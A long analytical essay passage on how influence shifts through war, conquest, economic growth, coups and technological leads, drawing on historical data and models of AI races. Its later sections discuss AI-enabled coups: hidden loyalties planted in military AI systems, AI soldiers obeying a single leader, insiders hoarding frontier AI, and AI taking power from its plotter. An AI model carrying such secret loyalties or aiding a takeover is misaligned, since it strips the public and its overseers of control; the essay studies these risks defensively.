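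Other researchers are more hopeful. *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) argues that irregularities in the Correlates of War figures misled earlier researchers, and that the risk of dying in battle fell significantly after 1945. Part of the disagreement is about whether to divide deaths by population. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to decline. Dividing still makes some sense for questions about shares, since ten million deaths are a smaller share of eight billion people than of two billion. Clauset also accepts that the causes of war may have changed since 1945, but he thinks a dramatic change would have shown up by now.

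None of this gives the share of influence that war settled, because the number of people a war kills often doesn't match how much influence it shifts. The war between Iran and Iraq from 1980 to 1988 killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers and left the border almost where it had been. In 1532 fewer than 200 Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in Peru, and killed several thousand of his followers in a few hours. Those deaths were a tiny fraction of the toll of either World War, but the attack began the Spanish takeover of an empire of perhaps ten million people.

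The distribution of influence gained in war could still be heavy-tailed. A handful of conquests in the Americas and India transferred far more people and land than hundreds of border wars did. Nobody seems to have fitted a curve to these transfers, as Clauset did for war deaths. If the pattern is similar, a principal that does well in nine wars out of ten may still lose most of its influence in the tenth.

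### British growth and British conquest

Output shares make it possible to set growth beside war. The economist Angus Maddison estimated them for much of the last two thousand years, and the Maddison Project continues his work. His figures for three countries, as percentages of world output, are:

| | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| India | 24 | 24 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
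| China | 25 | 22 | 33 | 17 | 9 |

The early numbers are partly guesswork. Capital as Power's *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates* argues that economic historians lack reliable figures even for Britain and the United States, and that relative output in the distant past may be unknowable. A difference of a point or two means little, but the main changes after 1820 would still appear despite errors of that size.

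Britain tripled its share of world output between 1700 and 1870. Over the same period it conquered India, which in 1870 still produced more than Britain did. The table does not show this transfer of power, because GDP measures the value added by production in a country or region (Our World in Data, *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, 2024), regardless of who governs it. Britain and India together produced 21 per cent of world output in 1870, so Britain governed at least that much, and less than half of it came from its own economy.

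Although Britain governed India, Indians consumed most of what India produced, and Britain could not have used that output as it used its own. But Britain set India's taxes, tariffs and laws, raised an army there, and chose the language of its higher courts and universities. If influence means being able to affect what happens later, conquest may have added as much to Britain's influence as growth did.

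The effects of conquest and economic growth are hard to separate because each helped the other. British mills spun cotton that enslaved people had grown on conquered land, and Hoffman thinks conquest even helps to explain who industrialised first. Industry, in turn, produced the steam-powered gunboats that Britain used against China in the First Opium War.

There are reasons to doubt that empire was the main cause of British growth. Spain and Portugal conquered early and widely but industrialised late, while Belgium industrialised before it had any colonies. The historian Patrick O'Brien estimated in 1982 that profits from trade with the poorer parts of the world could have paid for about 15 per cent of Britain's gross investment during the Industrial Revolution. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), emphasised land more than profits. He argued that cotton, sugar and timber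 from the Americas spared Britain from needing millions of extra acres at home.

How much of Britain's growth came from conquest matters less than one might expect. Between 1700 and 1870, Britain's output relative to the rest of the world's rose about 3.3-fold, bringing it to 9 per cent of world output. If conquest was responsible for a tenth of that growth advantage, Britain would have reached about 8 per cent without it. If conquest was responsible for half, Britain would have reached about 5 per cent. So even on the larger estimate, conquest added about 4 percentage points to Britain's own share, whereas rule over India added 12 points to the share Britain governed.

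Elsewhere, the credit cannot be divided between growth and conquest at all. According to Maddison's figures, quoted in the online magazine Silicon Canals, Western Europe's share of world output rose from 23.6 to 33.5 per cent between 1820 and 1913, while the combined share of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand rose from 1.9 to 21.7 per cent. Two-thirds of the West's gain therefore came in countries that settlers had built on land taken from other people. Conquest determined who owned the output of that land, and railways, factories and immigrants greatly increased it. Because the two effects multiplied each other, assigning a percentage to each would be meaningless.

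### China's rise without conquest

China after 1978 is the best case for the optimistic view. Its share of world output had fallen from a third in 1820 to about 5 per cent, but by Maddison's estimates it then tripled to about 15 per cent in 2003. At market exchange rates, its share rose from 1.6 per cent in 1990 to 18.7 per cent in 2021, according to the *China* page on the statistics site TheGlobalEconomy.com. Exchange rates exaggerate the rise, because they understated what people could buy with their money when China was poor. On either measure, China gained more share in a few decades than Britain's own economy gained in three centuries, without conquering another country.

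China's gain did not make the rest of the world poorer either. The University of Groningen's *The Maddison Project* reports that average output per person was 13.7 times as high in 2020 as in 1820. Most countries that lost share in this period still became much richer.

But war had decided who would govern China while it grew. The Communist Party took power in 1949 by winning a civil war, and the defeated Nationalists retreated to Taiwan, where the economy also grew very quickly. If the Nationalists had won on the mainland, China might have a similar share of world output today under a government with quite different aims. So even when the sort of growth optimists have in mind determines how much influence a country has, an earlier war can decide who holds that influence.

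### What do losers keep?

Economies often recover from defeat surprisingly fast. In *The Costs of Major Wars* (1977), the political scientists A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler projected each country's growth before the World Wars forward and compared the result with what happened. Winners and neutral countries ended up close to the projections. Losers suffered heavy losses at first but then grew unusually fast, and after 15 to 20 years they were back where they would have been without the war. Organski and Kugler named this recovery the phoenix factor.

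The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found something similar in Japanese cities. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) compares the growth of 114 cities before and after the American bombing of the Second World War, which destroyed almost half the buildings in the cities it targeted. The typical city was back at its old relative size within about 15 years. Nagasaki returned to its pre-war trend by about 1960 and Hiroshima by about 1975. If a city's size depended on luck and momentum, the bombing should have permanently reduced the size of the cities it hit relative to the others.

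If losers really recover this well, a restrained principal gives up less influence than the opening account suggested. In that account's example of seven conflicts, if each defeat took only half of what the restrained principal had at the time, its expected share would be about 31 per cent instead of 21.5.

Output and population don't show whether the defeated regimes kept their influence. By the late 1960s, West Germany and Japan had the second and third largest economies in the capitalist world, but the governments that had fought the war had no say in how anyone used that wealth. American officials drafted Japan's new constitution in about a week in February 1946. It took sovereignty away from the emperor and renounced war. Germany lost about a quarter of its pre-war territory, and the victors divided the rest. Germans in the west wrote a democratic constitution under Allied supervision,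 while the Soviet Union installed a communist state in the east.

Germany's defeat in the Second World War took influence from some Germans and gave it to others. The Nazi state lost all its power. Konrad Adenauer, whom the Nazis had removed as mayor of Cologne in 1933, became West Germany's first chancellor in 1949, so he gained influence that he wouldn't have had if Germany had won. Ordinary Germans in the west regained the vote. Economic recovery doesn't show who gained or lost influence, because the same factories and roads would have counted towards it whoever was in charge.

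The recovery also depended on what the victors wanted. American officials had seriously considered stripping Germany of much of its heavy industry. As the rivalry with the Soviet Union grew, the United States decided it needed prosperous allies and opened its markets to both countries. Marshall aid alone can't explain how well West Germany did, since Britain received more than twice as much. But a victor that wanted Germany to stay poor could probably have kept it poor for a long time.

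The Spanish who conquered the Aztecs and Incas had other aims. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521 with hundreds of Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies, after smallpox had killed many of the defenders. In Peru, the last Inca stronghold fell in 1572, and neither state was ever restored. The Spanish replaced the rulers, suppressed the public religion and took silver and labour for their own purposes. Over the following century, disease, forced labour and violence killed most of the population of central Mexico, perhaps 80 or 90 per cent, though estimates vary widely.

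Even here the losers kept something. Millions of people still speak Quechua, the main language of the Inca state. Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, kept its own government and exemptions from some taxes for generations. Mexico City, on the site of Tenochtitlan, is now one of the largest cities in the world, so the Aztec capital has fully recovered by the test that Davis and Weinstein applied to Hiroshima.

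Organski and Kugler's result also depends on the loser surviving as a state. Austria-Hungary broke up in 1918, and its successors could recover economically without restoring anything the Habsburg emperor had wanted. For a principal that cares about the long run, the important question about a defeat is whether the winner gets to choose the loser's institutions. The winners did so in 1945, and the losers' later wealth served the new institutions.

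### When did conquest pay?

A ruthless state has a clear advantage over a restrained one if it can seize a modern economy and use its output. Many people have doubted that it can. The Economist expects skilled workers to leave, or work badly, under an occupier, and adds that open trade lets a country buy what it once had to seize. The magazine cites the West Bank and Gaza, which Israel captured in 1967. In 2019 their output per person was $3,700, compared with $44,000 in Israel.

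In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman found that conquerors could profit from occupying modern societies if they were willing to be ruthless. He examined occupations of industrial societies, including Germany's rule over western Europe in the Second World War, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, Japan's empire in Asia and Soviet control of eastern Europe.

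Part of the reason is that rich societies have more that a conqueror can take. Suppose a farming population produces 100 units and needs 80 to stay alive. A conqueror can take at most 20. An industrial population that produces 500 and needs 100 could in principle give up 400. Industrial workers also depend on wages, food deliveries and electricity, which an occupier can cut off. A modern state has tax offices and police files that the occupier can take over. Germany controlled France with only a few thousand of its own police, because French officials did most of the work. In 1943 Germany took well over a third of French output.

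Less ruthless occupiers did worse. When French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr to collect overdue reparations, German miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and for months the occupation brought in less than it cost. It became profitable only after the German government, which had been printing money to support the strikers, gave up in September 1923. Britain and the United States then pressed for a settlement, and the troops left in 1925. Japan was much harsher. The Economist quotes Liberman's description of its colonies as an "economically booming and politically submissive empire", and adds that this took enormous brutality.

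Liberman's claim concerns places with a large surplus and occupiers who set out to take it, so the West Bank and Gaza are weak evidence against it. They were never rich industrial economies, and extracting income was not Israel's main reason for holding them. Afghanistan, another of the Economist's examples, is also weak evidence because it was one of the poorest countries in the world when the United States invaded in 2001.

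His evidence therefore supports the fear that scruples put a state at a disadvantage, because a state that refuses to starve or shoot strikers may be unable to profit from conquests that would enrich a rival. It is weaker evidence about the long run. Germany exploited France for only four years before losing the war. The Soviet Union took machinery and reparations from East Germany after 1945, but by the 1970s it was selling oil to its eastern European allies below the world price, partly to keep them stable. Japan's empire lasted longer, but Japan's attempts to expand it led to the war in which it lost the whole empire.

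An occupation can yield a profit every year and still reduce the occupier's expected long-run influence. If conquering a neighbour adds 10 per cent to a state's resources but also adds a 10 per cent risk that other states will unite and destroy it, its expected resources fall to 99 per cent of what they were. Germany and Japan ran far greater risks. Britain took India without provoking such a coalition and held it for well over a century.

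## Can a coup transfer a whole country's influence?

Germany had to defeat the French army before it could use French tax offices and police. People who seize power in their own capital can skip that step. The ministries, treasury and barracks are already running, and most of the staff come to work the next day. Earlier examples assumed that a war destroys a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, but a coup may involve only a few hours of shooting and destroy much less.

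A small group can therefore gain control of far more than its own resources. States fight wars with forces they have built up, whereas the winners of a coup take command mostly of soldiers who had worked for the government until then. A thousand plotters in a country of ten million are one person in 10,000, but if the army follows them, they can soon control the country's tax revenue.

### Why officers back the expected winner

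In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh examined why armies follow some coup plotters and not others. He used 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what they expect the others to do.

A colonel who dislikes the plotters may still join them. His choice will hardly affect who wins, but it will determine whether he ends up on the losing side, which could mean prison or death. If both sides punish their enemies equally harshly, he is safer joining the plotters once he thinks they have a better than even chance. If every colonel reasons this way, a rumour that raises their estimates of the plotters' chances from 45 to 55 per cent can bring the whole army over.

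The same thing can happen when some officers are more cautious than others. Suppose that out of 100 officers, 10 are plotters, 30 will join if they believe at least 20 already have, and 60 will join if they believe at least 35 have. If everyone knows the truth, nobody else joins and the coup fails. But if the plotters seize the radio station and convince everyone that 25 officers have joined, the group of 30 comes over. That makes 40, so the last 60 follow, and the plotters have gained 90 officers by exaggerating their support by 15. An evenly split army is unstable for the same reason. Whichever side seems to be falling behind loses supporters, so coups usually end with one side holding everything.

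Singh's theory also explains why coups are rarely bloody. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes his model as a standard game about a couple who prefer different evenings out but would rather go together than separately. Officers likewise disagree about who should govern, but many would accept a government they don't want rather than send their soldiers to shoot at one another.

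The coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 failed even though the top commanders supported it. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, recounts how Boris Yeltsin's supporters spread the story that troops were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters had much more force, but they came to doubt that their men would obey and called off an attack on the parliament.

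Singh's statistics are less convincing than his cases. They show that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, and that past successes make further success more likely. But Sutton (2016) points out in *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, that generals may win because they command more troops, not because people expect them to win. Orbach thinks Singh also underrates ideology and civilians. When junior officers occupied central Tokyo in 1936, some generals sympathised, but their support disappeared when the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt. This fits Singh's theory better than Orbach allows, since each officer could expect the others to obey the emperor. The failed coup in Turkey in 2016 is a more serious problem for the theory. The plotters announced their victory from a television station they had seized, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's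 phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

Foreign troops can also affect whether a coup succeeds, because they have less reason than local officers to join whichever side seems to be winning. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger attacked an air base in the capital, then moved towards the presidential palace and the national broadcaster. The government retook the base, reportedly with help from Russia's Africa Corps, and Algeria sent four fighter jets at the government's request, according to *Niger Retakes Military Base After Failed Coup Attempt* (2026).

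### How often do coups succeed?

The political scientists Powell and Thyne keep the most widely used list of coup attempts. They count an attempt when soldiers or other state insiders openly and illegally try to remove the country's leader, and they count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They list 491 attempts between 1950 and 2023, of which 245 succeeded. This averages between six and seven attempts a year worldwide, or about one per country every 25 years, but the attempts were spread very unevenly, with 23 in Bolivia and none in Mexico.

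More recent attempts have hardly changed the success rate. In late 2025, soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, while an attempt in Benin collapsed within a day. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts 11 successful takeovers in Africa since 2020. Powell and Thyne added Niger to their data on the day of the fighting, and say substantial revisions are coming.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Plotters succeeded in 54 per cent of the cases where they acted, or 41 per cent if conspiracies count as failures. Neither figure is the chance that an officer picked at random would succeed, because people mostly attempt coups when they think they can win.

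Holding power for a week also doesn't show that a coup's winner will keep it. About seven in ten African countries that have one successful coup go on to have another, according to African Arguments' *The Coup Costs More Than the Corruption It Claims to Fix*. The winner of a coup may therefore gain nothing lasting, even if the ousted leader loses everything.

### Russia in 1917–18

The Bolsheviks overthrew Russia's Provisional Government in November 1917 and held power for almost 74 years. They took over shortly before a long-planned election for a Constituent Assembly that was to write a new constitution. More than 40 million people voted. The Bolsheviks won just under a quarter of the vote, and the Socialist Revolutionaries, a party with mostly peasant support, won about 40 per cent. The Assembly met in Petrograd, the capital, on 18 January 1918 and refused to endorse the Bolsheviks' programme.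 Guards closed the meeting before dawn, and the government dissolved the Assembly. The Bolsheviks continued to run the state, with a small breakaway group of Socialist Revolutionaries as junior partner until March.

Soldiers near the capital matter far more in a coup than in an election, where all votes count equally, and this helped the Bolsheviks. According to figures Lenin published in 1919, they won nearly half the vote in Petrograd and Moscow, and nearly two-thirds among soldiers on the two fronts closest to those cities. Millions of peasants preferred the Bolsheviks' opponents, but they lived in villages far from any ministry.

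Restraint may also have weakened the Assembly's defenders. Boris Sokolov, who organised soldiers for the Socialist Revolutionaries, recalled that some regiments in the capital were willing to march in support of the Assembly if they could carry weapons. The party's leaders insisted on an unarmed demonstration, so the soldiers stayed in their barracks, and Bolshevik forces fired on the civilians who marched. Sokolov had reasons to blame his leaders, and armed regiments might have lost anyway. But if he was right, the party, which had won 40 per cent of the vote, lost nearly all its influence partly because its leaders had scruples about an armed march.

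Closing the Assembly did not give the Bolsheviks control of the country. Civil servants had gone on strike after the November takeover, and the State Bank had refused to release money until the Bolsheviks used force. By the summer of 1918, members of the dissolved Assembly were running a rival government on the Volga. The Bolsheviks had to build an army of several million and win a civil war in which millions of people died, most of them from hunger and disease. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states broke away, and by 1921 large-scale industry was producing about a fifth of what it had before the First World War. The coup gave the Bolsheviks the capital, its arsenals and the centre of the railway network, all of which helped them win the war, so their eventual control should be credited to both the coup and the war.

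Powell and Thyne's definition would exclude both seizures even if their data went back that far, because the Bolsheviks were outside the government in November and were already the government when they closed a legislature in January. A count of coups that leaves out takeovers by sitting leaders omits an important way for a majority to lose its influence.

### What lasts after a coup or an assassination?

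Countries that have coups are usually in trouble already, so the trouble, rather than the coup, might cause slow growth afterwards. *Political Man on Horseback* (Meyersson 2016) tries to separate the two by comparing successful coups with failed ones. Both happen in countries unstable enough for somebody to try, and luck often affects the outcome. During Napoleon's coup in 1799, for example, angry politicians attacked him in the Council of Five Hundred, and he needed his brother's help to get away.

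In the more democratic countries, a successful coup lowered growth in income per person by as much as 1 to 1.3 percentage points a year for a decade, leaving income roughly 9 to 12 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. In more autocratic countries, the estimated effects were smaller and positive, but too imprecise to support a conclusion. Meyersson argues that a coup in a democracy changes the institutions, while one in an autocracy often changes only the leader. The military may write rules that preserve its influence after it gives up power, as it did in Chile's 1980 constitution and Turkey's 1982 constitution.

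This method works well only if failed coups have little effect themselves and if luck separates failure from success. Both assumptions are doubtful. *The Rush To Personalize* (Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin) examines how dictators concentrate power after surviving a coup, so a country where the plotters failed doesn't carry on as before. Singh's finding about rank also means that successful plotters differ from unsuccessful ones. For these reasons, Meyersson also matched countries that had coups with similar ones that did not, and followed the same countries over time, with similar results.

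Other methods give broadly similar answers. Grier, Grier and Moncrieff (2025), in *Uncertain Times*, compare how incomes changed after successful coups with how they changed elsewhere. Their method works if either their model of which countries have coups or their model of how incomes would have changed without them is right. They find that income per person is 10 to 12 per cent lower five years after a coup, with no sign of recovery by that point. Tucker and Aya (2026), in *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, give more weight to countries without coups that resemble those with them. They find that total growth over the five years after a coup is about five percentage points lower.

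These losses are large for the population but small compared with what the winners gain. If a faction's share of influence in a country rises from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent while the country's income falls by 12 per cent, the faction still controls almost 90 times as much as before. The loss would matter more to a coup government that wanted to outgrow other countries.

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found a cleaner experiment in assassinations. Their paper *Hit or Miss?* (2009) covers attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004 and concentrates on the 251 in which the attacker fired a gun, set off a bomb or used some other weapon. The leader died in 59 of them. Attempts are more common in troubled times, but once the attacker has used a weapon, the leader's survival depends largely on chance. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes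 before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. Jones and Olken also checked that successful and failed attempts had happened in similar countries.

When an attack killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than when the autocrat survived. Democracies showed no comparable change. Part of the gap could come from autocrats who survive and then tighten control, and Meyersson faces the same difficulty with failed coups. Either way, a small accident affected who held power for years afterwards. Democracies seem better protected because their authority is divided, which makes their influence less dependent on one person but also makes them slow to act.

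### What if the soldiers never change sides?

Coup plotters have always needed many people to help them, or at least to stand aside. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this need, even in established democracies. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Someone at an AI developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to gain power until nobody could resist them.

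Singh's theory suggests that a coup would be more like an ordinary battle if AI soldiers had fixed loyalties. They wouldn't switch sides to avoid punishment, so a false broadcast would no longer win over the army. Suppose a plotter controls 10 of 100 equal military units and the other 90 reliably defend the lawful government. The ratio formula for contests, with a decisiveness of 2, gives the plotter about a 1 per cent chance of winning. With human soldiers, the same 10 units might have bluffed their way to control of all 100, so AI soldiers could make coups harder for colonels. But they could make coups easier for a president who already commands all 100 units, because nobody is left to resist if every unit obeys every order.

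Competition between AI developers would reduce the danger from insiders, because people at one company can't easily overpower everyone else if several companies have systems of about the same ability. But in a 2026 interview by Selcuk Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson argued that once AI can improve its own software, one company might pull ahead without building a new data centre, so outsiders might not notice. It might also keep its best systems for its own research, leaving perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand people in control. He put the chance of such an explosion in AI progress within five years at around 50 per cent. Even if he is wrong, competition does little to stop a president who buys obedient systems from every company.

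Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three suppliers each provided a third of an army's systems and one had a hidden loyalty, the plotter would control a third of the force instead of all of it. The ratio formula, again with a decisiveness of 2, gives the plotter a 20 per cent chance of victory. That is much better for the government than the certain defeat it would face if the plotter controlled the whole force, but it is still an alarming risk. The estimate assumes that the other two-thirds respond together and that nobody has found a weakness common to all three suppliers' systems.

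Legal limits on obedience address the danger from presidents more directly. Davidson told Gultasli that soldiers today have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and that officials can delay or question doubtful ones. Engineers could try to build AI systems that refuse in the same way. This would work best against plainly illegal orders. But many takeovers happen while the law is in dispute. The Bolsheviks, for example, issued a decree to dissolve the Assembly. An AI that follows the law would have to decide whose decrees counted. Somebody also needs the authority to correct the AI's mistakes, and a plotter with that authority could remove its legal limits.

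A plotter might also lose power to the AI. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who relied on AI to seize a country would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. This risk might discourage a careful plotter, but the majority would lose its influence whether the plotter or the AI ended up in control.

### Does growth protect a law-abiding majority?

Growth protects a majority's share of influence only if it lowers the risk of a takeover. If a country has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing self-government for good, the majority has a 37 per cent chance of keeping power for a century, whether the economy doubles or grows a thousandfold. If the annual risk is 0.1 per cent, that chance is 90 per cent.

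Rich countries have had few coups, which looks encouraging, but their wealth ought to tempt plotters. Suppose a plotter values success at B and would lose C by failing. A coup is worth trying if the chance of success, p, satisfies:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

If the gain from success (B) equals the loss from failure (C), the plotter needs a better than even chance of success. If growth then makes the country worth ten times as much to the winner, while prison remains about as bad as before, a chance of about 9 per cent is enough. Something in rich countries must outweigh this temptation. Their officers have comfortable careers to lose, and their governments can usually pay the army. A complex economy also depends on millions of people who may refuse to cooperate with whoever seizes power.

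AI could remove that last protection. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that elites have always depended on the population for output and military strength, and that capable AI and robots would end this dependence. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. In his account, strong competition between AI companies would limit their market power but would not make elites depend on the population again. Growth would then increase what a coup captures and make it easier to hold. The economic penalty that followed past coups might also shrink. Grier and colleagues attribute it largely to lower investment, weaker rule of law and more repression, and a ruler who owned the machines might depend less on other people's willingness to invest and work.

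The speed of growth also matters. Davidson suggests that political crises and technological change might happen about ten times as fast as in the past. A president's four-year term would then contain 40 years' worth of events, and voters would have far fewer chances to intervene. If the risk of a coup were fixed at 1 per cent a year, packing a century of growth into ten years would reduce the total risk, and the majority would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping power throughout. But if each new generation of AI brings its own opportunity for a takeover, faster growth brings those opportunities closer together without reducing their number.

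Slow human approval may therefore be worth keeping even if it weakens a country abroad. Suppose it adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of losing a decisive war but takes 0.2 points off the annual risk of a coup. Over a century, the majority's chance of keeping its influence would rise by about a tenth. Nobody has measured either effect, but a comparison that includes only foreign rivals will make slow approval look riskier than it is.

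## Does a lead in a key technology become lasting control?

A country or company that leads in a new technology might build a force that no existing army could resist, whereas the winners of a coup take over an army that already exists. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

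To gain control through a key technology, a contender must get ahead, turn its lead into power it can use against its rivals, and choose to use that power before they catch up. If each step has an even chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the contender has a one-in-eight chance of ending up in control. Restraint matters most in the first and last steps, because caution can keep a developer from getting ahead and scruples can stop a leader from using its power.

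### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had the most destructive weapon ever made.

The American nuclear arsenal grew slowly at first. It held 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to official figures that were secret at the time. The historian David Alan Rosenberg writes in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that the early bombs were kept in pieces and that assembling one took 39 men more than two days. Until 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them, all at one base in New Mexico.

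Even a much larger attack might not have won a war. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to kill 2.7 million people, in a country that had lost about 27 million while winning the Second World War, and to cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They did not expect it to force a surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

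The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was also of limited use in bargaining. It didn't stop Stalin from cutting the road and rail links to West Berlin in June 1948. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though none could carry an atomic bomb. The Western allies supplied the city by air for almost a year until Stalin gave way. Fear of the bomb may have kept Soviet pilots from shooting at the transport planes.

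Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Truman never adopted such a policy. NSC 68, a strategy paper that officials wrote for him in April 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because bombing alone probably wouldn't make the Soviet government surrender.

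International control failed too. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. This was another commitment problem, because neither side trusted the other to keep its promises later. The commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

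Soviet scientists were meanwhile catching up, with help from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, about eight weeks after the CIA's estimate. An American government that planned to act just before its monopoly ended would have thought in July that it had four more years.

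The United States had a clear lead in nuclear weapons, but it took most of the years of its monopoly to build an arsenal large enough to exploit that lead. It is therefore hard to tell whether it held back on moral grounds or because it expected an attack to fail. The evidence of restraint is slightly better for 1950, the year after its monopoly ended, when the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five, and Truman still called preventive war "the weapon of dictators". But Soviet troops could have retaliated against western Europe, so he also had selfish reasons to hold back.

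One case can't show how the next leader would behave. If someone initially thought that every frequency with which leaders might exploit such an advantage, from never to always, was equally likely, learning that one leader had declined should lower their estimate of the chance that the next would exploit it from a half to a third. Stalin might have chosen differently with the same bombs. The technology could matter as much as the leader. A country with a large lead in AI could run copies of its best system on every suitable computer it owned, without spending years building weapons one at a time. It might also try to outgrow its rivals without attacking anyone.

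### Trading safety for speed

Groves and his colleagues were racing Germany, which turned out to be far behind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman asked how careful AI developers would be in a race where the first to finish wins everything.

Each team in their model has a level of skill, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everybody. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success.

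How careful the teams are depends on what they know. With n teams and a maximum skill of M, the safety levels, none of which can exceed 1, are:

- M / (n × e) for every team, if nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own;
- own skill / (1 + e(n − 1)), if each team knows only its own skill;
- lead over the second team / e for the leader, if everyone's skill is public.

The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when e is 1.

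| | No information | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, maximum skill 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, maximum skill 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, maximum skill 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, maximum skill 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger because they make it more likely that another team is close behind the leader. But an extra team can reduce the danger when enmity (e) is low. If e is 0.1, the maximum skill is 1 and each team knows only its own skill, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from about 39 to 37.5 per cent, because the best of three teams is likely to be more skilled and can be more cautious.

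Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that teams in their model take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Teams that know nothing have no reason to behave differently from one another, but a team that knows it is weak will take risks to stay in contention, and a leader that knows a rival is close must respond. This is an argument against having AI companies publish how capable their systems are. It is a weaker argument against having them inspect one another's safety measures, which the teams in the model can't do and which could help companies agree to slow down together.

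A careful team in the lead can take some precautions and still win, but too much caution can lose it the race. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead, everyone knows this and e is 1. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still win. If it chooses 0.5, the second team can win with any level below 0.2. The careful team then has no influence, and the chance of disaster has risen from 70 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

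The model probably exaggerates how sharply a team's prospects fall when it is slower than its rivals. In the model, teams race to a single endpoint, only the first to reach it gains anything, and caution never prevents a setback that would have slowed a team down. If two companies can finish a month apart and both stay in business, the slower one loses much less.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

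A leader close to total dominance gives its rivals a reason to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, since they would be in danger whether the bidder controlled its AI or lost control of it. They might start by spying, then use cyberattacks to disrupt training, and bomb data centres if all else failed. The threat of sabotage would deter states from making the attempt. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and argues that it already describes the position of the great powers fairly well. To make the arrangement more stable, it suggests that states say in advance what would provoke them and build data centres far from cities.

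This would help a restrained state that had fallen behind. It would only need to be able to wreck the leader's AI, not match it, and wrecking a data centre is much cheaper than building one. But it would have to be willing to attack another country in peacetime based on a prediction. Groves recommended much the same thing in 1946, when the target had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the US government declined.

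Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that threats to sabotage AI projects would work like nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. Because AI progress is gradual, rivals may not agree on when a bid for dominance has begun, yet they have to act before it succeeds. Sabotage may also only delay the project. Israeli bombing destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then started a larger secret nuclear programme.

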